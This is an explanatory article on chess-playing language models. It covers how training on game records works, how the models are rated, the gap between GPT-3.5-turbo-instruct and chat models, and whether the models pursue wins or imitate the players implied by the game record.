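# Chess-Playing Language Models Trained on Game Records: Pursuing a Win or Imitating a Player

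## How a model trained on game records comes to play chess

A chess-playing language model is a neural network that picks its moves by predicting text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next. If its training text includes enough records of chess games, it learns to continue an unfinished game with a sensible move. Some of these models play as well as a decent club player.

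Ordinary chess programs work differently. Stockfish, an open-source engine far stronger than any human, has the rules written into its code and searches possible continuations for the move that leads to the best position. AlphaZero, a neural network from the company DeepMind, started from the rules and improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. Carlini (2023) pointed out in *Playing chess with large language models* that earlier machine-learning systems that played well needed designers to specify the board, the pieces and the goal. A model trained on game records is given none of this, so its good moves may come from pursuing a win or from imitating the sort of player who would have made them.

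### From a record to a move

Most chess games on computers sit in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain-text format set out in rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), the work of an internet newsgroup. Here is a very short invented game in that format:

```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "720"]
[BlackElo "690"]

1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Qxf7# 1-0
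```

The lines in brackets are the header. The moves follow, numbered in pairs with White's first. A capital letter names the piece (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, and N for knight), and pawns have no letter. The rest of the move gives the square where the piece lands. An "x" marks a capture, "#" marks checkmate, and "1-0" means that White won. In this game, White's queen and bishop both attack f7, Black overlooks the threat, and the game ends on move four.

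The header of a game record comes before the moves, so a model trained on full records processes the players' ratings, and even the result, before the first move. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes records of all its rated games, with both players' ratings in the header. By June 2026, the collection held about 7.95 billion games of standard chess.

Training works by next-token prediction. A token is the unit of text that the model handles, usually a word or part of a word. In Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, it is a single character, and 32 different characters are enough to write out any game. At each point in a record the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. Written out, training minimises

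−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at place t and the sum runs over all the places in all the records. This formula has no term for winning. The loser's moves count exactly as much as the winner's, and in the game above training raises the probability of Black's blunder, 3... Nf6, just as it raises the probability of the mate that punishes it.

The trained model produces a move by continuing an unfinished game record. Carlini's program sent it a header followed by "1. e4", and the model continued with "e5", a standard reply. The program then added the opponent's next move and sent back the longer record. Repeating this until somebody wins produces a complete game. The model doesn't need to keep any memory between moves, because the record contains all the moves so far.

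A game record lists the moves but doesn't show the board, so the model has to work out where the pieces stand. This is hard, partly because the model isn't given any of the rules, such as the one that allows castling only if neither the king nor the rook has moved earlier in the game. A model that keeps track of the position will predict the next move better than one that doesn't, so training favors tracking, though this doesn't prove that the model learns to do it.

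An error in Carlini's games illustrates that the model is continuing text. PGN uses "O-O" for kingside castling and "O-O-O" for queenside castling. When a human opponent castled kingside, the program sent the model a record ending in "O-O", and the model added "-O", which turned the opponent's move into queenside castling. Adding a space to the end of the record fixed the problem.

Researchers trained language models on game records several years before the method produced strong play. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) took GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on 2.8 million games. The model produced recognisable openings, but about 10% of its moves were illegal, and the program for playing against people had to filter them out. It did learn something from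 the headers, since the higher-rated player won 70.9% of the games it wrote by itself. A year later, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a smaller network of the GPT-2 design from scratch on up to 200,000 games. They tested whether it kept track of the pieces using prompts alone, reading the answer from the model's next prediction. Its predicted moves were legal 97.7% of the time, but neither group showed that its model played well.

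### Completion models and chat models

The procedure above assumes a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. A chat model has been trained further to answer in a conversation, and its input is formatted to mark who is speaking. If a chat model is given half a game, the text it continues is a conversation in which somebody has pasted a game record, and the likely continuation is a helpful reply.

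Completion models can also have instruction tuning (training to follow written instructions), so the distinction between completion and chat models is not the same as whether a model has had this training, though people sometimes confuse the two. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the OpenAI model that Carlini used, was an instruction-tuned completion model. It reached club strength, while OpenAI's chat models of the time played worse.

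### Temperature

A model's output is a set of probabilities, and something has to turn these into one move. The usual method is to draw at random, after sharpening or flattening the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written τ. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, the chance of playing it becomes

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the moves. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and the model plays each move as often as it predicts it. Suppose that three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At τ = 0.5 these become about 66%, 24% and 11%, and at τ = 0.1 the first move gets more than 99%. Near zero the model almost always plays its most probable move. (A model that spells out a move in several tokens applies the formula to each token in turn, so the result for whole moves differs a little.)

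The temperature setting can change a model's apparent strength considerably. A model that gives a blunder a 30% chance will make it in three games out of ten at temperature one and practically never at a temperature near zero, even though the network is the same. A figure for playing strength therefore means little without the temperature used.

### Measuring strength

Chess players measure strength by rating. Take one player's rating minus the opponent's and call the gap d. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the player's expected score is

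E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score E is 1/1.316, or about 76%. The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure for gaps of 198 to 206 points. A score of 76% over a hundred games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Papers on chess models often call this score a "win rate", even though it includes draws.

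The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate a model's rating from a match against an opponent whose rating is known. A model that scores 64% is estimated to be about 100 points above its opponent. This estimate is reasonable but inexact, because the formula only approximates how games turn out. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) reports that real results had drifted away from the official table, and that the federation compressed its whole rating list in March 2024 to bring the two back into line.

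The formula uses only the gap between two ratings, so adding 300 points to everybody on a site would change no predictions. A number like 1700 therefore means something only within the pool of players that produced it. Instead of Elo, Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system by the statistician Mark Glickman. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Glickman (2000) objected that Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, whether they rest on a handful of games or on thousands. New players on Lichess start at 1500, and Lichess warns in *Chess rating systems* that its ratings often run higher than those of FIDE or the rival site Chess.com and aren't directly comparable with them. The header tags in the Lichess database are named WhiteElo and BlackElo, although they hold Glicko-2 ratings. Many training sets for chess models come from that database, so "a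 1700 player" in a paper about these models usually means someone rated 1700 on Lichess.

Stockfish's skill levels provide a third scale. Researchers like Stockfish as an opponent because it is free, can play any number of games, and can be weakened by choosing a lower level. But its strength at a given level also depends on the thinking time and the computer. Karvonen tested the effect of thinking time at level 0, the weakest. The developers had estimated its rating at 1320 with two minutes a move, which is far too slow for thousands of test games. He gave it a tenth of a second a move and had it play 1,000 games against the same level with ten seconds a move. The faster version scored 45%, which by the Elo formula puts it about 35 points behind, and he settled on a rating of roughly 1300. At higher levels, reducing the thinking time weakens Stockfish much more. A result such as "beats Stockfish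 level 3" is therefore hard to compare between papers, and even harder to convert into a rating against people.

Stockfish is also useful for evaluating play. At full strength it scores any position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a sharp drop in a player's score after a move marks that move as a mistake. These scores can also decide unfinished games. Karvonen's models could read only 1,023 characters of a game record, so he stopped each game after 90 turns and gave the win to whichever side Stockfish scored as more than 100 centipawns ahead.

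### Looking inside the network

Researchers use two methods to study what a model computes to produce a move, since the moves alone don't reveal this. The network turns input text into output probabilities through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Karvonen's models, each list has 512 entries.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact off that list. To find out whether the activations carry the position of the pieces, one trains a separate probe for each square. It multiplies the activations by a table of weights and returns a probability for each of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. One then tests the probe on games it hasn't met. A probe is too simple to work out a chess position from a list of moves, so if it succeeds, the network must have done most of the work already. The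 right comparison is with a probe on an untrained network of the same shape, since plenty of squares are easy to guess. (Corner squares in the opening nearly always hold rooks.)

Still, information can sit in a network without affecting its moves. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and watch the play, a method known as steering. They add a vector, a list of numbers of the same length:

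x′ = x + αv

Here x stands for the activations, v for the direction of the change and α for its size. The direction may come from a probe, or it may be a skill vector, which is the mean activations over many games between strong players minus the mean over games between weak ones. If adding the vector makes the model play better and subtracting it makes the model play worse, then the model's choice of moves depends on something that lies along that direction. If α is too large, the model writes illegal moves and random characters.

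### Two readings of the same play

As a working definition, a system is pursuing a win if it chooses moves because they lead to winning, and would choose other moves if those would win more often. If a model fits this definition, training on game records has produced a system that uses its representation of the position to find winning moves.

The other reading is conditional imitation. The model produces the move that a player of the kind implied by the text so far would probably make. In effect it forms an estimate of the player's strength r from the header and the earlier moves, and weighs its predictions accordingly:

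P(move | text) = Σ P(r | text) × P(move | text, r)

where the sum runs over the possible strengths. Good moves come out when the text points to a good player. The model might know a great deal about chess on this reading too, but it would use that knowledge to predict people, including their mistakes.

In the short game above, White's 3. Qh5 threatens mate on the next move. Black can prevent it easily, for instance with 3... g6, which blocks the queen's path to f7. A model that pursues a win plays 3... g6 or another move that stops the mate, whatever the header contains. The header gives Black a rating of 690. If players at this level usually miss the threat and reply 3... Nf6, attacking the queen, a conditional imitator set to play its most probable move does the same and loses at once. If the header named two grandmasters instead, the imitator might well switch to 3... g6, and the move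 would no longer distinguish it from a model that pursues a win.

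## GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the weaker chess of chat models

Before September 2023, people who played chess against a language model usually played ChatGPT, which soon lost track of the pieces and made illegal moves. Grant Slatton (2023) hoped to build a GPT-4 bot rated about 1000. He gave the model long instructions and descriptions of the board, and had it reason step by step, but it lost badly even to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

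OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023, and the same day Slatton reported that it played at a rating of about 1800. His prompt imitated the record of a grandmaster game, and he typed in Stockfish's replies by hand. The model beat Stockfish at level 4, which he rated at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, which he rated at 2000. It never tried an illegal move. Other people quickly reproduced the result. Carlini, a casual player, lost to the model himself and connected it to Lichess as a bot that anyone with an account could challenge.

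Slatton noticed that in the games the model lost, it could still predict, after a blunder, the Stockfish move that punished it. He guessed that a small amount of search would take the model past 2000. His observation about blunders fits both readings of the model's play. An imitator of strong players would have learned that they punish mistakes and sometimes make them. A system that pursued a win but couldn't look ahead would find the punishment only after making the blunder.

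### Rating and illegal moves

Slatton's estimate came from a handful of games. With a budget of $100, Mathieu Acher (2023) collected 878 automated games for *Debunking the Chessboard*, 573 of them with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. His usual prompt opened with a header for an invented world championship match between Magnus Carlsen (2885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (2812), with White listed as the winner. In 439 of the games, the model played Stockfish from the normal starting position, at skill levels with estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000.

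Acher converted the results into a rating with FIDE's table. In the 369 games where the model made only legal moves, it scored 38.5%. That gives it a rating of 1743, about 80 points below its average opponent. If every game with an illegal move counts as a loss, the score drops to 32% and the rating to 1696.

These figures mix two temperatures. With all games counted, the model's rating was 1742 at temperature zero and 1519 at 0.8, so the higher temperature alone lowered the rating by more than 200 points. Acher's final estimate was 1750, plus or minus 50. The real uncertainty is larger because the ratings of Stockfish's levels are also estimates.

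Acher also tried a second header, with different names and ratings of 2737 and 2612. The model's rating at temperature zero was 1752, practically the same as before, and he concluded that there was no magic header. But both headers describe elite players, so we can't tell from his comparison how the model would have played if the header had named two beginners.

The reports about illegal moves seem to conflict. Slatton saw none, and Carlini's bot made at least a few thousand moves without one. Yet Acher found an illegal move in 70 of his 439 games, or 16%. Most of the conflict goes away once one looks at what he counted:

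| What the model wrote instead of a legal move | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0" (White wins), or the beginning of it | 53 |
| A pawn promotion without the new piece, such as "gxh8=" | 6 |
| The beginning of a comment, which PGN allows between moves | 5 |
| A move that the rules forbid | 6 |

Only the last row shows the model getting the position or the rules wrong. In some of these games it moved a pinned piece and exposed its own king, and in others it moved a piece through another one. These six games are 1.4% of the total. Since the games against Stockfish contained 23,066 moves, the model broke the rules about once in 3,800 moves. At that rate Carlini should have seen roughly one illegal move, so it isn't surprising that he saw none. Another user in Slatton's thread ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. This agrees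 with Acher's figure of 0.3% illegal moves, which counts everything in the table.

The model had Black in nearly all of the "1-0" games, so in effect it was resigning. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish, and in 44 of them White had a forced mate or an overwhelming advantage. A system pursuing a win would have played on, because a weakened Stockfish can still blunder. Strong human players usually resign in such positions, so their game records tend to stop there, and a model that continues records would stop there too. The header also made "1-0" more likely because it already gave the result as a White win. Acher called the output an accident of text completion but noted how accurately it reflected the position.

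Acher tested whether the model had simply memorised games by starting 73 games with ten random moves, which lead to positions that hardly occur in real play. The model produced an illegal move in only two of them. He also had it play 61 games against a program that chose its moves at random. The model won 44 of the 45 games in which all its moves were legal and drew the other. The other 16 failed mostly because of unfinished promotions and stray comments. A model that relied on remembered games would have done much worse in both tests, so this one must have been tracking the position fairly well.

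### The same tests with chat models

Acher ran three other OpenAI models against Stockfish. One of them, text-davinci-003, was an earlier completion model.

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Rating, all games counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 98% | none |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 93% | none |
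| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |

GPT-4 was further behind GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct than the percentages suggest. GPT-4 didn't resign or leave promotions unfinished (Acher's program completed promotions automatically), and nearly all its failures were illegal moves. It made illegal moves more than 20 times as often as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Even in the games it finished legally, it scored only 7%.

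The chat models needed a different prompt because they tended to respond to a bare game record with explanations instead of moves. Acher therefore told them they were grandmasters and sent the moves one at a time, as messages in a conversation. He concluded that training for chat had made the models worse at chess, but acknowledged that the different prompt might be responsible and that nobody outside OpenAI knew what chess data each model had learned from.

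### Why were the chat models weaker?

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight widened the comparison to 13 models, each playing Stockfish at its lowest setting. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than every other model, according to a LessWrong summary of the experiment, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*. The others included open models from several companies. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, lost all 50 games (Dataconomy, 2024). The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did only slightly better, with or without instruction tuning.

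Slatton blamed the chat models' weaker chess on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers to shape a chat model. Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, had earlier said that GPT-4 played at about 1800, which Slatton took to mean the model before chat training. OpenAI had published nothing on the subject. Acher put the chat version at about 1300. If both figures and Slatton's reading are right, GPT-4 lost about 500 points during chat training.

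Better evidence comes from an open model that is available both before and after chat training. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model, unrelated to Karvonen's, that its developers trained further on games, puzzles and chess websites. The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three moves. The base version found a correct move in 27.9% of the positions and the chat version in 21.3%. With ten attempts at each position, the figures were 58.7% and 38.0%. Chat training seems to have weakened this model's chess, although the chat version may also have suited Tang's prompts less well.

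One objection to this explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is itself a tuned model, so tuning doesn't always ruin chess. Chat training also probably contains very little chess, so it isn't obvious why it would do much harm. And Dynomight found no comparable gap between base and chat models from other companies. The base versions of Llama were about as bad as the tuned ones, so there was no skill for tuning to destroy. But a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Dynomight had prompted the base models with instructions, whereas base models work best when given a text to continue. A fairer prompt might have made them look better.

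Some models may have been trained on more chess than others. This would explain why every version of Llama plays badly. It would also explain why text-davinci-003 produced an illegal move in all but one of its 73 games, even though it received the same kind of prompt as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. A completion format is not enough if the model never learned to play.

OpenAI has published one relevant fact: GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only those of players rated 1800 or higher. This appears in an appendix, quoted by Willison (2024), to OpenAI's 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, which used chess puzzles in testing whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games, though that is a reasonable inference from how well it plays. A user in Slatton's thread pointed out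 that somebody had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months before the release and, more speculatively, that this might have led OpenAI to train for it.

The filter affects how to judge whether the model pursues a win or imitates a player. A model whose chess games all come from players rated above 1800 would play at about club level just by imitating them, so GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating is roughly what imitation would predict. The match is only rough, since the 1800 and Acher's 1750 may come from different rating scales. A model trained on those games would also have seen few games by weak players, apart from any on ordinary web pages in its training data. If a header with low ratings failed to make it play badly, that might be because it had never learned how weak players move.

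Tang's experiments show that a language model's size is a poor guide to how well it plays chess unless one also knows what it was trained on. He trained a network called KinGPT, with only 25 million parameters, on pairs of a position and its best move. After training on 13 million puzzle positions, it found a correct move in 81.7% of his test positions, far more than ChessGPT, which is over a hundred times larger. When he trained the same design on about 55,000 positions from Stockfish's games, it found one in only 2.2%. These networks learned from best moves rather than game records, so they don't show how GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct acquired its skill.

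**The architecture is different.** Dynomight also considered whether some detail of OpenAI's networks suits them to chess. Little evidence supports this. Small networks of the standard GPT design learn to play well from game records alone, so no special design is necessary. A related suggestion was that different types of training data compete, so a network becomes good at chess only if chess makes up enough of the mixture. This could be true, but these results can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that some models were trained on more chess.

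One explanation is that the chat model still has the ability, but a conversation doesn't bring it out. Dynomight adopted a version of this view a week after the first post. The follow-up, which Willison summarises, tested various prompts and fine-tuning on GPT-4o, a chat model that had played badly in the first round. Adding three examples of the task to the prompt helped a lot, as did asking the model to repeat the whole game before giving its next move. With both changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The repetition probably works because the model then produces its move at the end of a game record, which is where moves appear in its training data. Listing the legal moves in the prompt made GPT-4o play worse.

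The chat version of GPT-3.5 gave similar results. Acher sent it the moves one at a time, and it finished only two of 30 games against Stockfish without an illegal move. Yet *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post from before GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct appeared, reported that ChatGPT could play at a rating of about 1000 with the right prompt. Another experimenter sent ChatGPT the full list of moves on every turn and asked for the next one without an explanation. It almost always played legally and reached a rating of 1402 on Chess.com after 19 games.

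Dynomight's two posts are easiest to reconcile if both the data and the format matter. The first shows that most language models can't play at all, whatever their tuning, most likely because their training lacked chess. The second shows that a chat model that has learned to play can still do badly in an ordinary conversation. Tuning may also weaken play, as it seems to have done in ChessGPT, but it isn't needed to explain most of GPT-4o's gap.

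### A closer look at the prompt format

The most detailed study of the format took place in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers took about 6,000 slow games between people on Lichess, 500 games between different levels of Stockfish, and 300 games played by GPT-3.5 models. They cut each game off at a random point and asked for the next move at temperature one. They recorded how often the move was illegal and, for legal moves, measured "regret", which is how much lower Stockfish rated the resulting position than the one its own move would have produced.

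Given a PGN record, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo received the game either as a single message containing the whole record so far or as a conversation in which the user's messages held one side's moves and the assistant's messages held the other's.

Among the chat prompts that almost always produced a recognisable chess move, the best led to an illegal move in roughly 5% of cases and the worst in a little over 25%. Small changes to the prompt had large and unpredictable effects. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped a great deal, while adding examples of correctly written moves hurt badly. Dynomight later found that examples helped GPT-4o, though they were of a different kind. Asking for play at a 2000 level made almost no difference to the number of illegal moves.

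With the best chat prompts, the chat model's average regret was not clearly different from that of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. To compare models on equal terms, the researchers used only positions in which every model had made a legal move. As they pointed out, this removes many of the hardest positions, where a difference in move quality would be most likely to show. If the result also holds for those positions, it would mean that the chat model chose about equally good moves when its moves were legal, and that the chat format interfered more with tracking the position than with choosing good moves.

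The chat model did markedly better when it continued games by players rated at least 1800 on Lichess than when it continued games by players rated below 1400. Instructing it to play at a 2000 level had helped very little, so the moves already in the record seem to have mattered more than the instruction. A model that imitates the level of play in the record would behave this way. The difference could also arise because games between weaker players lead to stranger positions, which are harder for the model to follow.

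The researchers then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt, using a best-of-N method in which the model proposes several moves and learns from the best of them. If the chat model simply hadn't understood the task, this practice should have brought all the prompts to about the same level. The models trained on prompts that contained the whole game in one message did end up making illegal moves at similar rates and usually chose the same moves, but those trained on the conversational layout remained clearly worse. None of the fine-tuned models played legally as consistently as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

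The gap persists even though the two layouts contain the same moves in the same order. A person who could play from one could play from the other after a minute's practice. The researchers concluded that a model's performance after fine-tuning on one format is weak evidence of what it could do with another.

Commenters thought this went too far, mainly because the fine-tuning may have been too light. OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. More data, or training the full network, might have closed the gap. One commenter noted that an unlucky random seed can spoil a fine-tuning run. Another suspected that the result was specific to GPT-3.5 and chess, because the model had probably seen an enormous number of games in exactly the standard notation and would be at a disadvantage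 with any other layout. The objections don't dispute the measurements, but they limit the conclusion to the fact that one modest round of training failed to transfer the skill from one layout to another. A heavier round might well have succeeded.

Prompt format also affects models without chat training. Tang added a line to his prompts that gave the number of moves to checkmate. The share of legal answers rose from 5.5% to 20.0% for one 3-billion-parameter base model, but fell from 19.3% to 3.1% for another with the same size and training data. Neither model had any real chess skill, so the line is unlikely to have affected their reasoning about the position. A low score with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a language model can't play.

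This sensitivity is some evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 plays chess as a general system pursuing a win, because such a system would have the same goal in a conversation as in a game record. The evidence isn't decisive, since a model must understand the position to pursue a goal well, and an unfamiliar layout may prevent it from working out where the pieces are.

### What remains unknown about the model

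OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat model GPT-3.5-turbo share the same underlying network or pretraining data, although their similar names suggest it. If they don't, the difference between their chess results can't isolate the effect of chat training.

Outside researchers can't settle these questions by examining the network, since they can only send the model text and read its replies. In November 2024 Willison described GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as OpenAI's last remaining completion model. It is unclear whether OpenAI still offers the model in late 2026. If not, researchers can no longer repeat the experiments above.

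### General models in 2026

The successors to the chat models of 2023 and 2024 play much better chess, though progress was slow at first. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 50 models, only the strongest reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3, on its low setting, reached a rating of 758.

By October 2026 the best general models had passed a rating of 2000. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had three general models play 32 games each against eight engines of different strengths. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna 1822, all with high reasoning budgets. The ratings follow the Lichess scale, on which the median grandmaster is rated about 2730. With so few games, each rating could easily be off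 by a hundred points, so the order of the top two is not certain. More games would have been expensive, because a single game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost over $15. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may well be stronger.

These ratings aren't on the same scale as Acher's 1750, but the two best models are probably stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the models the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a one-line code for where the pieces stand, and asked them to analyse the candidate moves before choosing one, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had to produce its move immediately, as the next few characters of a game record.

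Another benchmark, ChessBench by the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, also ranks a version of Gemini-3.1-Pro first but rates it far lower, at 1149. The blogger jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, took this as a sign that language models are barely at novice level and can't reliably keep track of the board. On the same benchmark, a version of Claude Opus made legal moves only 8% of the time, and 73% of the time when it was given a list of them. The two tests use different rating scales, but that alone can't explain a gap of a thousand points for nearly the same model. The prompts and the amount of reasoning allowed probably account for much of it, as they did in 2023. The low score also doesn't show that Gemini is unable to play, since it played competitively against much stronger engines in the other test.

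Bhaskar and colleagues also built a specialised model, QUEEN, which reached a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in words. It combines a small language model with Leela, a chess neural network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. When the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares at an early stage of training, the rating dropped from 1782 to 514, the same rating they give a model that lost all 32 of its games.

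## The same model given joke openings and implausible move histories

In an ordinary game, a system trying to win and a system imitating strong players choose much the same moves, so GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's results against Stockfish don't show which it is. Game records in which the likely next move is a bad one are more useful. People experimenting with the model found some of these within days of its release.

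### The Bongcloud

The Bongcloud is a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move (1. e4 e5 2. Ke2). The king blocks White's queen and bishop and can no longer castle, so Black gets a good game just by bringing out the pieces normally. Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct this opening under a header for a drawn game between Garry Kasparov (rated 2900) and Magnus Carlsen (rated 2800). The model copied White's mistake with 2... Ke7, which Carlini called one of the worst possible replies.

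The move is a sensible prediction, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in. Carlsen once played it against another grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura, who replied 2... Ke7, and they quickly drew. Carlini's header contains Carlsen's name and a drawn result, which may have made the joke reply more likely. He didn't report trying the opening under other headers.

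This is a single prompt, but the reply is hard to explain if the model was pursuing a win. The game was only two moves old, so the model can't have lost track of the board, and much better moves such as 2... Nf6 are among the most common in chess.

Another player took the joke further. White walked the king from e2 to h3, and the model copied every step until its own king stood on h6. After each side brought out a knight, White began playing seriously, moved a pawn to uncover a check from the bishop, and gave checkmate on move nine. The player thought the model was at heart a storyteller, and that a person who knows how the story usually goes can exploit that.

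A less extreme opening also seemed to weaken the model's play. A player rated in the 1900s lost more blitz games to the model than he won, and estimated its strength at around 2000. He then played an unconventional but solid opening and kept the position closed, and in that game the model looked no better than OpenAI's chat models. This was only one game, and the model may simply have seen few positions of that type.

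### The same position with two histories

Carlini also ran a larger test using tactics puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle is a position from a real game in which one side has a winning or clearly best sequence of moves. The model needed a full game record to play well, but the puzzle database, which then held 3.5 million puzzles, gives only the position and a link to the original game. Carlini took about 0.1% of the games on Lichess and matched them to their puzzles, which gave him several thousand puzzles with complete game records.

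For each puzzle, his program sent the model the moves leading up to the position and asked for the next one. If the answer was right, the program added the opponent's reply and asked again. The model had to get every move right to pass, and an illegal move counted as a failure. The model's results were uneven. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 by capturing a piece that looked safely defended, but failed another in which it only had to push a pawn.

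Carlini then changed the move histories using a program called proofgame, which searches for a legal sequence of moves that ends in a given position, however foolish the moves are. In one of his examples, a player loses the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away too. The final position is identical to the one in the real game. The model was only about half as good at solving the puzzles when given these histories.

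A player seeking only to win would have almost no use for the history. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a neural-network design for chess, lists what a complete description of the state of a game contains besides the position of the pieces:

- whose turn it is
- which castling moves are still allowed
- whether a pawn can capture en passant, which is legal only immediately after the enemy pawn has advanced two squares
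- the information needed for the draw rules on repeated positions and on long stretches without a capture or pawn move

Two games that match in all these respects have the same best moves. These exceptions seldom matter in a tactics puzzle, so they are unlikely to explain why the success rate halved.

Leela, a network trained to win, relies little on the history of the game, as one would expect. It normally receives the last eight positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) replaced the earlier positions with zeros, copies of the current position or an invented history, and in most cases Leela's output hardly changed. After a little further training to ignore the history completely, it played as well as before.

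The history is more useful for predicting people. *Maia-2* (2024), a network that predicts human moves, omits it because the designers thought it had little effect on people's choices. Kumar S (2026) tested this in *Otter* with a similar network. Adding the last 20 moves made it 5.24 percentage points better at predicting the next human move than a version that received only the position. Some of this gain may have nothing to do with skill, since people tend to respond to whatever the opponent just did, but it still gives an imitator a reason to use the history that a system pursuing a win lacks.

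Not every language model is sensitive to the move history. In *ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, withholding the history changed one model's results by only 1% to 5%. But that test only removed each game's real history, which is a much milder change than supplying an absurd one.

### How a bad history could imply a bad player

Carlini suggested that the model might be adjusting to the level of play in the record. If the earlier moves make no sense, the game is probably between weak players, so the next move is likely to be one a weak player would make. This is conditional imitation. A small calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how strong the effect could be.

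Suppose that 90% of the players in the training data are strong and 10% are weak. Strong players find the best move in a puzzle position 60% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. With no other information, the model should give the best move a probability of

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Now the record contains an odd move, one that a strong player would make with probability 0.1% and a weak player with probability 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the player is weak becomes

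(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 85%

and the probability of the best move falls to

0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 26%

One odd move cuts the figure by more than half, even though the position and the model's knowledge of chess are unchanged. The move has such a large effect because it is 50 times as likely to come from a weak player.

The calculation extends to several odd moves if we assume that a player of a given strength makes each one independently. It can also account for a header naming two grandmasters, which might lower the initial probability of a weak player from 10% to 0.1%.

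| Odd moves in the record | Probability of a weak player, no header | Probability of the best move | Probability of a weak player, grandmaster header | Probability of the best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 56% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 85% | 26% | 5% | 58% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 20% | 71% | 31% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 20% | 99% | 20% |

The header keeps the model playing well after one odd move but not after three. Carlini's absurd histories contain many more than three, so on this account the model should play poorly after them whatever the header contains.

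The table gives the probabilities that a perfect predictor would assign. A model plays the best move at these rates only when sampling at temperature one. Near temperature zero, its success rate falls only in positions where the change in estimated strength makes a wrong move the most likely. Weak players' errors are often spread over many moves, so the best move can remain the most likely even with a probability of 26%.

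When the header names two world champions, the Bongcloud (2. Ke2) is better evidence of a joke than of a weak player. Here too, the model infers what kind of game it has been given and continues it.

### Or has the model lost track of the board?

Carlini's second explanation for the puzzle result is that the strange moves may have disrupted the model's internal record of where the pieces stand. A model with the wrong position in its activations will choose bad moves whether it is pursuing a win or imitating a player, whichever player that is. If this explanation is right, the puzzle experiment doesn't count against pursuit of a win.

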